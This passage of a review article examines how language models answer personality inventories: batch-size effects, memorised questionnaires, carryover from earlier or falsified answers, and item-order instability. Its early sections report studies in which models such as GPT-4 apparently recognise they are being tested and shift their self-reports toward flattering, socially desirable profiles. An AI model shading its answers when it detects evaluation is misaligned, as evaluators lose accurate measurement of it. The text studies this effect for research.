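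O'Malley also discusses two explanations that don't require the model to recognise that it is being evaluated. A longer prompt full of clinical questions might make the model answer more formally and clinically. Or a mixture of positive and negative items might balance out and draw the ratings towards the middle of the scale. The Big Five results contradict the second explanation, since all of GPT-4's scores moved away from the middle as the batch grew. The effect of length is harder to rule out. The labelled single item shows that scores can shift without a long prompt, but length could still have an effect when the prompt is long.

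Ma and colleagues have some evidence that scores move when more items share a prompt. Their test, the Core Sentiment Inventory, gives the model a list of ordinary nouns and verbs, such as "party" or "testing", instead of statements about personality, and asks whether each word brings to mind comedy or tragedy. The optimism score is the share of words that the model links to comedy in both of two runs, and the pessimism score is the share that it links to tragedy in both. When the researchers lengthened the list from 10 words to 100, Llama 3.1's pessimism score fell from 0.36 to 0.25 and its optimism score rose from 0.42 to 0.49. GPT-4o's pessimism score fell from 0.31 to 0.24, while its optimism score rose less steadily, from 0.50 to 0.55.

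Ma and colleagues regard these changes as minor, and they are smaller than the shifts in GPT-4's personality scores. But they go in the same direction, and recognition cannot easily explain them. The instructions are worded the same way whatever the list's length, so a model that can recognize a psychological test can do so with ten words as well as with a hundred. Long lists may therefore make some models more positive in general. That could contribute to GPT-4's shift between 10 and 20 items, where recognition is already close to its maximum. It is less useful for explaining the shift between one item and five, because the shortest word list had ten words.

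O'Malley suggests separating these causes by keeping prompt length constant. An experimenter could surround each item with neutral filler, or use the same prompt with and without a statement of its purpose. An experimenter could also label the Big Five items as a different survey, such as one about hobbies. If GPT-4 gave more flattering answers whatever the label, the effect would have little to do with personality tests.

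### Where the preference for desirable answers may come from

In *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, a press summary of the study, Salecha attributes the effect to the final step of training, in which people choose the responses they prefer. A model trained on many such choices also learns what kind of character people like.

Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons*, gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also been trained to follow instructions and suit human preferences. The additional training systematically moved the scores towards desirable traits. This makes it plausible that the preference for desirable traits comes from training, but the study compared score levels, whereas Salecha and colleagues measured how much scores change with the batch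 size. A direct test would run the batch-size experiment on a base model and on the tuned version of the same model. If the base model's scores shifted just as much, the additional training could not be the main cause of the shift.

### What familiarity with the questionnaires explains

Personality inventories and their scoring keys are available on many websites, so language models have probably been trained on them. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe the general problem of data contamination in *Large language model psychometrics*. A model trained on the test items may reproduce memorised patterns instead of showing its own traits.

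Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, measured how well 21 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, know four published questionnaires. The following results are for the 44-item Big Five Inventory:

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a missing keyword | 36% correct | 82% correct |
| Name the trait that an item measures (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
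| State the score of each answer option (average error in points) | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Choose the option that gives a required score (average error in points) | 0.35 | 0.00 |

The last task required the lowest, middle and highest scores, so a model that always picked the middle option would be off by 1.33 points on average. Most models did much better, and several made no errors.

The models did worst when asked to write out an item from its number in the inventory. On average, correcting their version would have taken more single-character changes than a typical item has characters. They may still have seen the items before, since some models paraphrased them and others refused because of copyright.

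Han and colleagues interpret the results as strong contamination, but some of the tasks are better tests of memory than others. Anyone who understands English can match an item about being talkative to extraversion, especially since the prompt listed the five traits, and can also work out which answers count in favour of a trait. Filling in a missing keyword is better evidence of memory, because little in the phrase "someone who is …" points to "reserved". GPT-5's 82 percent on that task therefore probably reflects exposure to the inventory.

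Familiarity helps to explain how a model can recognise a personality survey from five items. Having memorised or worked out the scoring also explains how it can move all five traits in a flattering direction when some items require agreement and others disagreement. But this does not explain why the shift is flattering. A model could use the same scoring key to produce a gloomy or average profile just as easily, as it did when Han and colleagues asked for low and middle scores.

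Familiarity alone also doesn't explain why the number of items matters. In Han and colleagues' tasks, the models named the trait and applied the scoring with only one item in view, so they knew enough to give a flattering answer to that item. If GPT-4 could do the same, then a larger batch mainly led it to use knowledge it already had. That fits the labelling experiment, in which the survey's name was enough to do this.

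The results with paraphrased items also suggest a limited role for memory, since changing the wording should have weakened a shift that came from reciting remembered text. But a paraphrased inventory is still recognisably a personality inventory, so the experiment does not rule out an effect of general familiarity with such tests. Salecha and colleagues expect similar shifts in other widely published measures, but perhaps not in those that are rare in training data or have no obviously good answer. An unpublished inventory about equally desirable traits could test both conditions together, but researchers would have to vary them separately to show which one matters.

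### Newer models

Salecha and colleagues tested models from 2022 to 2024, which their developers have since replaced several times. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the batch-size experiment with a Big Five inventory on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest work, O'Malley's, gives health questionnaires to models from 2024 and compares only single items with the full list.

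Other studies of newer models do not report the batch size. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for both openness and conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism on the Big Five Inventory, but only 3.10 for extraversion, slightly below the human average. Most people would consider the first three scores desirable, but the extraversion score suggests that a newer model does not simply choose the flattering end of every scale.

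Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested how newer models answer when asked to look good. Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played 50 invented people with known Big Five profiles. They answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the second instruction moved all five traits towards the desirable end in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

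Newer models can therefore still produce the flattering profile, but the experiment does not show that they do so without being asked. If anything, it suggests that giving a model a description of a person reduces the effect, because models told to answer honestly followed their assigned profiles fairly closely, even though those profiles left plenty of room for more flattering answers.

Okada and colleagues also used a format that could help test what causes the batch-size effect. They paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked the models which was more accurate. A model can't make itself look much better by choosing between such statements, and only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. An experimenter could present these pairs one at a time and in batches of increasing size. If the batch-size effect nearly disappeared, the likely cause would be the models'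 tendency to choose desirable answers. If it stayed, the length of the list or the model's earlier answers would deserve more attention.

Results from older models can't be safely extrapolated to current ones. The trend in Salecha and colleagues' data points to larger shifts in current models, and newer models such as GPT-5 know the published inventories better than most of their predecessors. In O'Malley's data, however, o1 shifted least on anxiety and depression and most on alcohol, while GPT-4o mini did the reverse. O'Malley concludes that no single correction would work for all models and questionnaires. GPT-4's shift of 1.20 standard deviations shows how large the effect can be, but researchers have to run the inventory at more than one batch size to measure the effect in a current model.

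## Do a model's earlier answers steer its later ones?

Salecha and colleagues changed GPT-4's scores just by naming the survey, so part of the batch-size effect does not depend on earlier answers. To test whether earlier answers also have an effect, researchers can keep, shorten or falsify the record of them. *CAPE* includes experiments of all three kinds.

### The same inventory with and without a history

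*CAPE* gave seven models a 120-item Big Five inventory. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all from 2024 or earlier. Each question showed one statement, such as "You worry about things", with five options from "(A) Very Accurate" to "(E) Very Inaccurate". The models answered the items either with no history (single-item administration) or with the full history (sequential administration). None of the prompts included an instruction to be consistent.

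The researchers ran the inventory three times in each condition while varying one feature of the procedure. They changed the temperature (0.5, 1 and 1.5), the wording of the options, the order of the options, the instructions or the wording of the items. They then counted the items that received the same score in all three runs:

agreement rate = (number of items k with s₁ₖ = s₂ₖ = s₃ₖ) / 120

Here s₁ₖ is the score of item k in the first run, and so on. A model that picked one of the five options at random each time would have an agreement rate of about 4 percent. A model that chose the same option for every item in every run would reach 100 percent, so a high rate means the answers are repeatable, whether or not they describe the model well.

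These are some of the contrasting results:

| Model | Feature varied | Agreement without history | Agreement with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Option order | 45.0% | 90.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Option wording | 11.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Instructions | 13.3% | 76.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Item wording | 28.3% | 65.0% |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | Option order | 36.7% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Instructions | 52.5% | 32.5% |
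| Llama-3.1-405B | Option wording | 61.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Temperature | 40.0% | 24.2% |

Agreement was higher with the history in 26 of the 35 comparisons (seven models on five features), lower in eight and equal in one. When the researchers changed the order of the options, the history raised agreement in all seven models.

*CAPE* attributes most of the drops to small models that make poor use of their context, and GPT-4-Turbo's drop to its heavy training in following instructions. Size can't fully explain the drops, because the largest Llama model also became less consistent when the option wording changed. The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers, but left it out of the main comparison. Its agreement rate fell from 64.2 percent without the history to 14.2 percent with it. They suspect it overanalysed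 the questions and changed its strategy from run to run, sometimes matching its earlier answers and sometimes looking for the pattern the user expected.

Carryover could also lower the agreement rate. If a high temperature produces a different first answer in each run, and every later answer follows the first, each run will be internally consistent but the three runs will disagree. In the extreme case, where a model picks its first answer at random and then repeats it 119 times, all three runs would match only 4 percent of the time. A low agreement rate with the history included therefore doesn't show that the model's earlier answers had no effect.

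The second main measure in *CAPE*, trajectory consistency, compares how scores rise and fall over the inventory in different runs. The researchers smooth each run's scores over four neighbouring items, rescale the runs to the same average and spread, and fit a curve with an uncertainty band to each. The measure is the area where all three bands overlap, divided by the total area they cover. For GPT-4-Turbo with changed option order, it rose from 17.3 percent without the history to 68.3 percent with it. The measure can miss a change in trait scores because rescaling gives a run the same curve even if every score is one point higher.

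The two measures sometimes move in opposite directions. When the instructions changed, Claude 3.5 Haiku's agreement rate was higher with the history than without it (32.5 versus 25.8 percent), but its trajectory consistency was lower (8.2 versus 23.2 percent).

### More repeatable answers, but a different profile

Keeping the history also changed the answers themselves. *CAPE* compared four of the models' scores on each item with and without the history. Gemini-1.5-Flash changed least, followed by Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-3.5-Turbo changed most. The two GPT models also had the largest shifts in their Big Five profiles.

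GPT-4-Turbo therefore has two profiles, and both are fairly repeatable. With identical prompts and a temperature of 0, 84.2 percent of its answers matched across three runs without the history and 92.5 percent with it. Repeatability alone can't show which profile describes the model better. The *CAPE* researchers acknowledge this and use role-played characters to look for an answer.

They discuss how large the shifts were but not whether the new profiles were more flattering, so their discussion is not evidence for or against the social desirability effect that Salecha and colleagues found.

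### A shortened history and a false one

To find out how the history makes answers more consistent, the *CAPE* researchers gave GPT-3.5-Turbo only the most recent question-answer pairs and dropped the older ones. If the model keeps k pairs, the probability of its answer to item t is

p(rₜ | qₜ₋ₖ, …, qₜ, rₜ₋ₖ, …, rₜ₋₁)

When k = 0, the prompt includes no earlier question-and-answer pairs, so each item is given alone. As k increased, the inventory scores came closer to those with the full history. The researchers conclude that the earlier pairs work like examples in a prompt. In what is called in-context learning, models can pick up a task from a few worked examples without any change to their weights.

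Some of this convergence is unavoidable. With k = 20, the first 21 items have the same context as they would with the full history, and once k reaches 119 this is true of every item. The experiment would be more informative if a few pairs produced most of the change in the later items. The experiment also removes items and answers together, so the earlier items, rather than the model's answers to them, could have caused the shift.

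The researchers avoided this problem by giving the models a false history. The four models had chosen the neutral option, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", for only two or three of the 120 items. The researchers rewrote the conversation so that the model appeared to have chosen it for every earlier item, then asked the next item as usual. The earlier items were the same as before, so any systematic change in the model's later answers had to come from the rewritten ones.

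All four models chose the neutral option more often. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose it for every item, while the two GPT models chose it for about 30 to 35 of the 120. This is clear evidence that earlier answers steer later ones, even though the models had not given those earlier answers themselves.

The size of the effect can be expressed as a copying rate. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) describes a respondent who sometimes repeats the previous answer and otherwise answers the new question on its own. If r is the probability of repeating, a the earlier answer and b the later one, then:

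P(b | a) = r + (1 − r) p(b) if b = a

P(b | a) = (1 − r) p(b) if b ≠ a

Kang uses this model for pairs of yes/no questions, but it also fits a history of identical answers. A GPT model that picks the neutral option for about 2 percent of items without the false history and 27 percent with it has a copying rate of roughly a quarter. The rate is 1 for Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B.

*CAPE* interprets the GPT models' resistance as a sign that they also rely on an intrinsic personality. The result shows only that something besides the false answers influenced the answers to the other 85 to 90 items. That could be a stable set of traits, the wording of each item, or a general preference for one end of the scale, which even a model with no personality could have.

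The models also rank differently on the two tests. Gemini-1.5-Flash's answers changed least when it was shown its own history, but followed the false history completely. A model's own earlier answers mostly match what it would say anyway, so a small shift with a genuine history doesn't mean that earlier answers have little influence on it.

### Copying an option or keeping up a respondent

A model's earlier answers could steer its later ones in two ways. The model could repeat the option it has been choosing, regardless of the items' content. Or it could infer from those answers what the respondent is like, for example nervous, and answer as such a person would.

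Reverse-keyed items can tell these apart. Suppose that a model has just answered "Very Accurate" to "Get upset easily", a forward-keyed neuroticism item. The table shows what each process predicts for the next item, with the scored value in brackets:

| Next item | Keying | Copying the option | Keeping up the respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have frequent mood swings | forward | Very Accurate (5) | Very Accurate (5) |
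| Am relaxed most of the time | reverse | Very Accurate (1) | Very Inaccurate (5) |

Both processes lead to the same answer on the forward-keyed item but to opposite ends of the scale on the reverse-keyed item. On a balanced scale, copying pulls the trait score towards the middle, as any response bias does, whereas continuing to answer as the nervous respondent pushes it towards 5.

The false history in *CAPE* can't separate copying earlier answers from playing a consistent person. The neutral option scores 3 whichever way an item is keyed, so a model that copies it gives the same answers as one playing an indecisive person. An experimenter could instead fill the history with "Very Accurate" for every item, or with the answers of a consistently nervous person, and then check the model's answers to the reverse-keyed items that follow.

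Another analysis in *CAPE* comes closer to such a test. It compares the models' answers on 38 pairs of items with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others", and 73 pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say". The models mostly gave matching answers to the similar pairs but often failed to give opposite answers to the opposite pairs, which is what copying earlier answers would produce.

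A general habit of agreeing would also produce this pattern, even if the model couldn't see its earlier answers. If a model agrees with 80 percent of all items regardless of content, it will answer 68 percent of the similar pairs consistently (0.8² + 0.2²) but only 32 percent of the opposite pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Meyer and colleagues found strong response bias in models that saw only one item at a time, so this explanation is a serious one. To attribute the failures to copying, researchers would have to show that the failures become more common when the model can see its earlier answers.

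### How one planted answer changes the next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured how a single earlier answer affected a later one in 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions covered 120 things or groups, such as chess or lawyers. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. The model then saw a first question, an answer Armstrong had inserted as the model's own reply, and a second question about the same subject. The prompt did not instruct the model to be consistent.

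The planted answer was either Yes or No, and the two conversations were otherwise identical. Armstrong calls the difference it made the coupling:

coupling = log-odds(Yes to the second question | first answer Yes) − log-odds(Yes to the second question | first answer No)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No. If a model says Yes to the second question with a probability of 0.6 after a Yes and 0.4 after a No, the coupling is about 0.8. A positive coupling means that giving an answer to the first question makes the model more likely to give the same answer to the second.

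A model that just copies the earlier answer should have a positive coupling for every pair of questions. This was true of the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters. The planted answer changed its probability of Yes by 71 percentage points on average. In the other models, the average change was between 6 and 22 points.

Only one other of the 19 instruction-trained models, a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, had a positive coupling in well over half of its pairs (71 percent). In the remaining 17, between 12 and 56 percent of pairs had a positive coupling, so a Yes often made the next Yes less likely. Instruction training seems to contribute to this. Mistral-7B had a positive coupling in 93 percent of pairs before such training and 48 percent afterwards, and the share also fell in the two Qwen models that Armstrong could compare in this way.

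The meaning of the questions can explain a mixture of positive and negative couplings, but not the lowest shares of positive ones. Someone who calls chess a sport has a reason to deny that it is mainly a hobby, whereas someone who calls lawyers honest will probably also call them trustworthy. About a sixth of Armstrong's pairs combine two favourable judgements of the same social group. If a model has a positive coupling in only 12 percent of all pairs, one favourable judgement must have made the other less likely in some of these. Such a model may tend to vary its answers, much as people in Schwarz, Strack and Mai's experiment took a second question to be about something new.

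Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's share rose from 12 to 81 percent when the prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent. The same earlier answer can therefore have opposite effects depending on whether a model answers as itself or plays a person.

Armstrong also looked for the effect inside the models. While a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. Changing the planted answer from No to Yes moved these numbers in a similar direction regardless of the question's subject. When Armstrong removed this direction from the activations, at most 17 percent of the coupling remained in any model, while removing a random direction left most of it. Whether the second answer moved towards Yes or No depended mainly on the second question. So a model seems to record the first answer in a general form, something like "I said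 yes", and to use that record differently for each new question.

That mechanism fits neither plain copying nor a full picture of a respondent. It may work differently in a personality inventory, because Armstrong's questions had only two possible answers and were not about the model's own character. The effect on the answers is also smaller than one might expect from the couplings, because in about two thirds of the pairs the model was already at least 99 percent certain of its answer to the second question when it saw that question alone.

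Kang found the same near-certainty in a pilot study of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. For 17 of 18 pairs of questions, at least one of the answer distributions put almost all the probability on one answer, which makes small influences hard to see. Several results also changed when Kang swapped the labels for yes and no, so a model may be reacting to a letter as well as to its meaning. In *CAPE*, the letter A always stood for agreement, even when the order of the options changed, so its results can't show whether a model that repeats "C" is copying the letter or the neutral judgement.

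### When a history adds up to a character

The clearest evidence that a model can infer what kind of respondent gave earlier answers comes from longer histories. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) showed models up to 128 statements, each with a question about whether the model would say it. The answers in the history were those of a particular character, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. In each set, the answer that fitted the character was Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half.

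Because of this balance, a model that always repeated Yes or always repeated No would match the character only half of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the study's main model, the share of answers that matched the character approached 100 percent as the history grew, so the model must have used the content of the statements together with the answers.

The change was slow at first, then rapid, and finally levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues describe it as the gradual accumulation of evidence. If p is the probability of an answer that fits the character and N is the number of earlier answers, then:

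log(p / (1 − p)) = b + γN^(1−α)

The constant b measures how likely the character was from the start, γ measures how much evidence the answers provide, and α measures how quickly further answers lose weight. With the invented values b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the character's probability is 2 percent with no earlier answers, 8 percent after four, 50 percent after 25 and 98 percent after 100. A short test could therefore show almost no carryover in a model that would change completely over a 120-item inventory.

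These models normally reject the characters used, and every answer in the history fitted the character. A model's own answers to an inventory are less uniform, so they provide weaker evidence for any one character. But they mostly support the character the model already tends to present, and Bigelow and colleagues found that some characters with a higher starting probability needed fewer examples.

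Llama-3.1-8B gave quite different results in this study, in Armstrong's and in *CAPE*. It adopted a character from a balanced history, moved away from a single planted answer in 81 percent of Armstrong's pairs, and followed a long run of neutral answers completely. A fixed copying rate can't explain all three results. How the history affects the model's answers seems to depend on what the history contains, and a long run of identical answers contains little except a pattern to repeat.

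### From one questionnaire to another

A model that forms a picture of a respondent should be able to predict their answers about one subject from their answers about another. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested this with the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires. The questionnaires had 114 items and 16 subscales in total, and covered empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, views of the self, life satisfaction and loneliness. For each student, the researchers put the answers to one questionnaire into the prompt and asked the model to answer an item from another questionnaire as that student would. They used each questionnaire in turn as the source.

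Each new item went into a separate call, so the prompt contained the student's answers but none of the model's own. The experiment therefore tests how the model uses a record it is given, without the feedback that builds up when its own earlier ratings are in the prompt.

Hsu and colleagues compared the correlations between subscales in the students' data with the correlations between the students' scores and each model's predictions. They tested 14 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models reproduced the human pattern better. For the largest instruction-trained Qwen model, the two sets of correlations were themselves correlated at r = 0.81.

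The larger models also exaggerated the pattern. In that Qwen model, the slope of the model's correlations against the human ones was 1.53, so where one human correlation was 0.10 higher than another, the model's was about 0.15 higher. In the smallest Qwen model with the same kind of training, the slope was only 0.52.

Part of the exaggeration may come from chance variation in the students' answers, which weakens the human correlations. Correcting for this at the level of the seven questionnaires still left slopes between 1.19 and 1.39 for the models with at least 7 billion parameters. The same correction at the level of the 16 subscales lowered the slopes to between 0.62 and 0.92. Hsu and colleagues trust the second result less because several subscales have only two items, which makes their reliability hard to estimate. The evidence that the models reproduce the pattern is therefore stronger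 than the evidence that they exaggerate it.

The researchers also split the sample into random halves 2,000 times to see how closely two groups of students would agree. Two of the larger models, both without instruction training, matched the human pattern slightly less well than the two halves usually matched each other.

Simple copying is a poor explanation for these results. The mood and life-satisfaction questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items, so a model that copied high ratings from one to the other would make distressed students look satisfied with their lives. Hsu and colleagues also found that the predictions were no closer to the human pattern when the prompt already contained the student's answers to the same questionnaire. The average error was 0.293 for these pairs of subscales and 0.284 for the others. But a little copying may remain. Subscales that were unrelated in the students'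 data tended to have slightly positive correlations in the models' predictions, which could happen if the models sometimes repeated high or low ratings.

The researchers then looked for the same structure in the activations. For each subscale, they found a direction by comparing a model's activations when the person in the prompt had the highest possible score with those when the person had the lowest. In the largest instruction-trained Qwen model, subscales that go together in people also tended to have similar directions, with a correlation of 0.66 between the two patterns. In the seven models without instruction training, this correlation was never above 0.14.

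In a second test, the researchers tried to predict the students' real scores on the other questionnaires from the model's activations just before it answered. For the instruction-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 78 of 96 predictions were better than chance, though the average correlation was a modest 0.29. The activations therefore contain information about the student that goes beyond the questionnaire in the prompt.

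Neither test shows that the model uses this information to answer. The largest Qwen model without instruction training exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, but its directions hardly matched the human pattern. When Hsu and colleagues altered activations directly, the answers changed, but the results varied between models and methods. They treat these interventions as exploratory and do not claim to have found the mechanism.

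The prompts also limit the comparison with an ordinary inventory. Hsu and colleagues told the models to answer as the student would, "maintaining consistency with this psychological profile". The prompts in *CAPE* and Armstrong's prompts contain no such request. The questionnaire experiment therefore shows that a model can answer consistently as a particular respondent when told to, but not that it does so whenever its context includes earlier answers. Hsu and colleagues got similar results with prompts without the questionnaire's name and in a chat format, but they report no version without the request for consistency.

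Researchers may want this kind of carryover in simulated surveys. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform that gives models the life stories of invented respondents, adds each question and answer to the context by default so that the simulated person's later answers fit the earlier ones. An early answer that doesn't fit the life story also becomes part of the character the model plays.

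## Does the order of the items matter, and do the answers repeat?

If a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, the order of the items determines which answers can influence which. In a 120-item inventory given in one conversation, a model rates "Get upset easily" with nothing before it if the item comes first, but after 119 other items and ratings if it comes last. Researchers have tested whether order matters by shuffling the items. Some found hardly any effect, while others concluded that a new order alone can change a model's measured personality.

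### When order can make a difference

Order can't matter when each item is given separately, because the items never share a context. In the other two modes, order determines which ratings the model has already given when it reaches an item. If researchers split the inventory into batches, shuffling also changes which items share a prompt.

An order effect is easy to miss when every run uses the same order, because it shifts the scores by the same amount each time. The scores can repeat perfectly and still all be too high. If each run uses a new random order, the effect appears as a spread between runs, with standard deviation σ. Averaging over K random orders reduces the standard deviation to σ/√K. Researchers can only sample the orders, since 44 items can be arranged in about 2.66 × 10⁵⁴ ways.

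Most shuffling experiments set the temperature to 0 so that the model gives its most probable answer, but some randomness can remain. When *CAPE* ran the inventory three times with identical prompts, a full history and a temperature of 0, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave the same answer each time to only 92 percent of the items. Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B repeated every answer. A few changed answers after shuffling are therefore weak evidence of an order effect in a GPT model, unless the researchers also know how many answers change without shuffling.

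### Trait averages that barely move

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the 44-item Big Five Inventory in its published order, in one fixed shuffled order and in 100 random orders. They used 100 combinations of instructions, item wording, language, answer labels and order of the answer options. These were the average scores:

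| Trait | Published order | One fixed shuffle | 100 random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.51 | 4.44 | 4.39 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.20 | 4.19 | 4.16 |
| Extraversion | 4.11 | 4.07 | 3.94 |
| Agreeableness | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.15 |
| Neuroticism | 2.27 | 2.36 | 2.44 |

The largest difference was 0.17 points, and none of the 15 comparisons was significant at the 5 percent level. Huang and colleagues conclude that item order does not affect the scores.

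The significance tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Average scores under the published order and the random orders differ by 0.17 points for both extraversion and neuroticism, with almost equal spreads, yet the reported p-values are 0.05 and 0.36. An ordinary t-test on equal numbers of runs would give nearly the same p-value for both traits. The averages are better evidence, and they are close between the published and random orders.

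But close averages don't show how much a single run depends on its order. If one order raises extraversion and another lowers it, the effects cancel in the average over 100 orders. The spread between runs could reveal such effects, but it also includes the effects of language, wording and answer format. In each condition, the standard deviation of every trait was between 0.38 and 0.46. Independent order effects with a standard deviation of 0.1 would raise a spread of 0.40 only to 0.41, a change too small to notice in this experiment.

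In the study's main experiment, Huang and colleagues tested 2,500 combinations of instructions, wording, language and answer format, shuffling the items each time and putting 17 to 27 of them in a prompt. They found that GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores varied much less between these runs than scores vary between people, but GPT-4-Turbo's standard deviations were between 0.72 and 0.87, about the same as the human values of 0.7 to 0.9 that they cite. Because the experiment varied many features at once, it can't show how much of this variation came from the order of the items.

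They also repeated the inventory on GPT-3.5-Turbo every two weeks from September 2023 to January 2024, during which OpenAI switched versions of the model. The trait averages stayed within about 0.2 points of their overall level. Of the ten extremes (the highest and lowest average for each trait), only the highest agreeableness score differed significantly from its overall average, at 4.37 compared with 4.20. An average over many shuffled runs can therefore be stable for months, but a single run can still differ from it, and the average's stability doesn't show by how much.

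### Profiles that shift with the order

*CAPE* gave its inventory sequentially in three orders: random, grouped by trait, and rotating through the traits. Schell and Oswald had tested the same three orders on students and found that they had little effect.

GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo also had stable profiles across the three orders. Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B did not, and their profiles shifted most when the items were grouped. The researchers describe the GPT models as robust in the way people are. They show the profiles only as charts, and don't measure how large the shifts were or compare them with repeated runs in the same order. The lack of that comparison matters less for Gemini and Llama, because both had given the same answers every time an identical prompt was repeated.

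The two models that repeated their answers perfectly under identical conditions were also the most affected by a new item order. They were also the ones that chose the neutral option for every item after the researchers falsified their earlier answers. A strong dependence on the conversation history can explain these results. Such a model repeats its answers when the same items come in the same order, because the history is the same, but a new order changes the history and therefore the answers.

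A model's tendency to continue its earlier answers may also explain why grouping had the largest effect. When the items for a trait are grouped, a model with this tendency carries its first few ratings over to the rest of the group. In a random or rotating order, ratings of other traits come in between, and their influence may partly cancel. *CAPE* does not test this explanation, but an experimenter could do so by keeping the groups and falsifying only the first answer in each.

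### 250 orders of the same questionnaires

The largest shuffling experiment is part of PERSIST, a set of tests that Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) present in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*. In this experiment, 23 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 405 billion parameters answered the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 items on manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. Only four of the models had 50 billion parameters or more. Each model answered the items one at a time, with the earlier items and answers kept in the conversation, in 250 random orders at a temperature of 0.

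For each item, they calculated the standard deviation of the model's answers across the 250 runs. Larger models varied less, and the correlation between size and this standard deviation was highly significant. But changing only the order still produced standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters. A model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 5 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a modest amount of variation for one item.

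Part of the improvement in larger models may not reflect greater stability, because these models also gave more extreme answers, with higher scores on the desirable traits and lower scores on neuroticism and the three dark traits. The scale stops at 5, so when a change in item order would otherwise push an answer above 5, the answer stays at 5 and looks constant. Tosato and colleagues mention this ceiling effect but do not estimate its size.

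The model's uncertainty explains some of the variation. The researchers measured it with perplexity, which for a single answer is 1 divided by the probability the model gave it. A perplexity of 1 means the model was certain, and 2 means it gave the answer a probability of one half. Items with higher perplexity tended to vary more across orders, with a correlation of 0.47. Some answers must therefore have changed even though the model was fairly certain each time.

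Tosato and colleagues tested whether the wording of the questionnaires also contributes to the variation, since a language model has no obvious way to rate "Is depressed, blue". They rewrote the items to suit a language model, changing this one to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before, and the models were less certain of them.

The model's answers became steadier when it played a Buddhist monk and less steady when it played a person with schizophrenia. According to the paper's summary, misaligned characters in general increase variability. However, the antisocial character's answers did not differ significantly in variability from the ordinary assistant's.

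Reasoning made the answers less repeatable. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight family, answers varied more at higher levels of reasoning effort, and in the Qwen3, DeepSeek and Claude models they varied more with reasoning than without it. Yet perplexity fell in most of the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification in each run and then gives the answer that follows from it, so it assigns a high probability to its answer each time even though the answers differ. DeepSeek-R1's low agreement rate in *CAPE* fits this account. However, the reasoning experiments used a temperature of 0.6, so their results mix the effect of item order with that of random sampling, which has many more opportunities to change the answer during a long chain of reasoning.

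Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack "the architectural foundations for genuine behavioral consistency". The models' instability is real, but the experiment doesn't show that the architecture causes it or that it is larger than a person's. People also change some of their answers when they see the same items again, and the experiment didn't have the same person answer 250 shuffled copies for comparison.

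### History helps large models and hurts small ones

Tosato and colleagues tested whether the conversation history itself makes answers less repeatable. They used 100 rewordings of each item and compared how much the answers varied with and without a history. They varied the wording rather than the order because shuffling has no effect on items asked in isolation.

When the models could see their earlier answers, the answers of the four models with at least 50 billion parameters varied less, while those of the 19 smaller models varied much more. Across all 23 models, the correlation between size and the change in variability was −0.51 (p = 0.013).

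The paper also reports p-values below 0.001 for each of the two size groups. A two-sided version of its signed-rank test can't give a p-value below 0.125 with only four models, so the test for the four larger models must count individual items as separate cases. The result shows that conversation history made most items more repeatable in these four models, but not that it would do so in other large models. The two conditions also differ slightly in their instructions, because the full explanation of the scale comes with every isolated item but only with the first item of a conversation.

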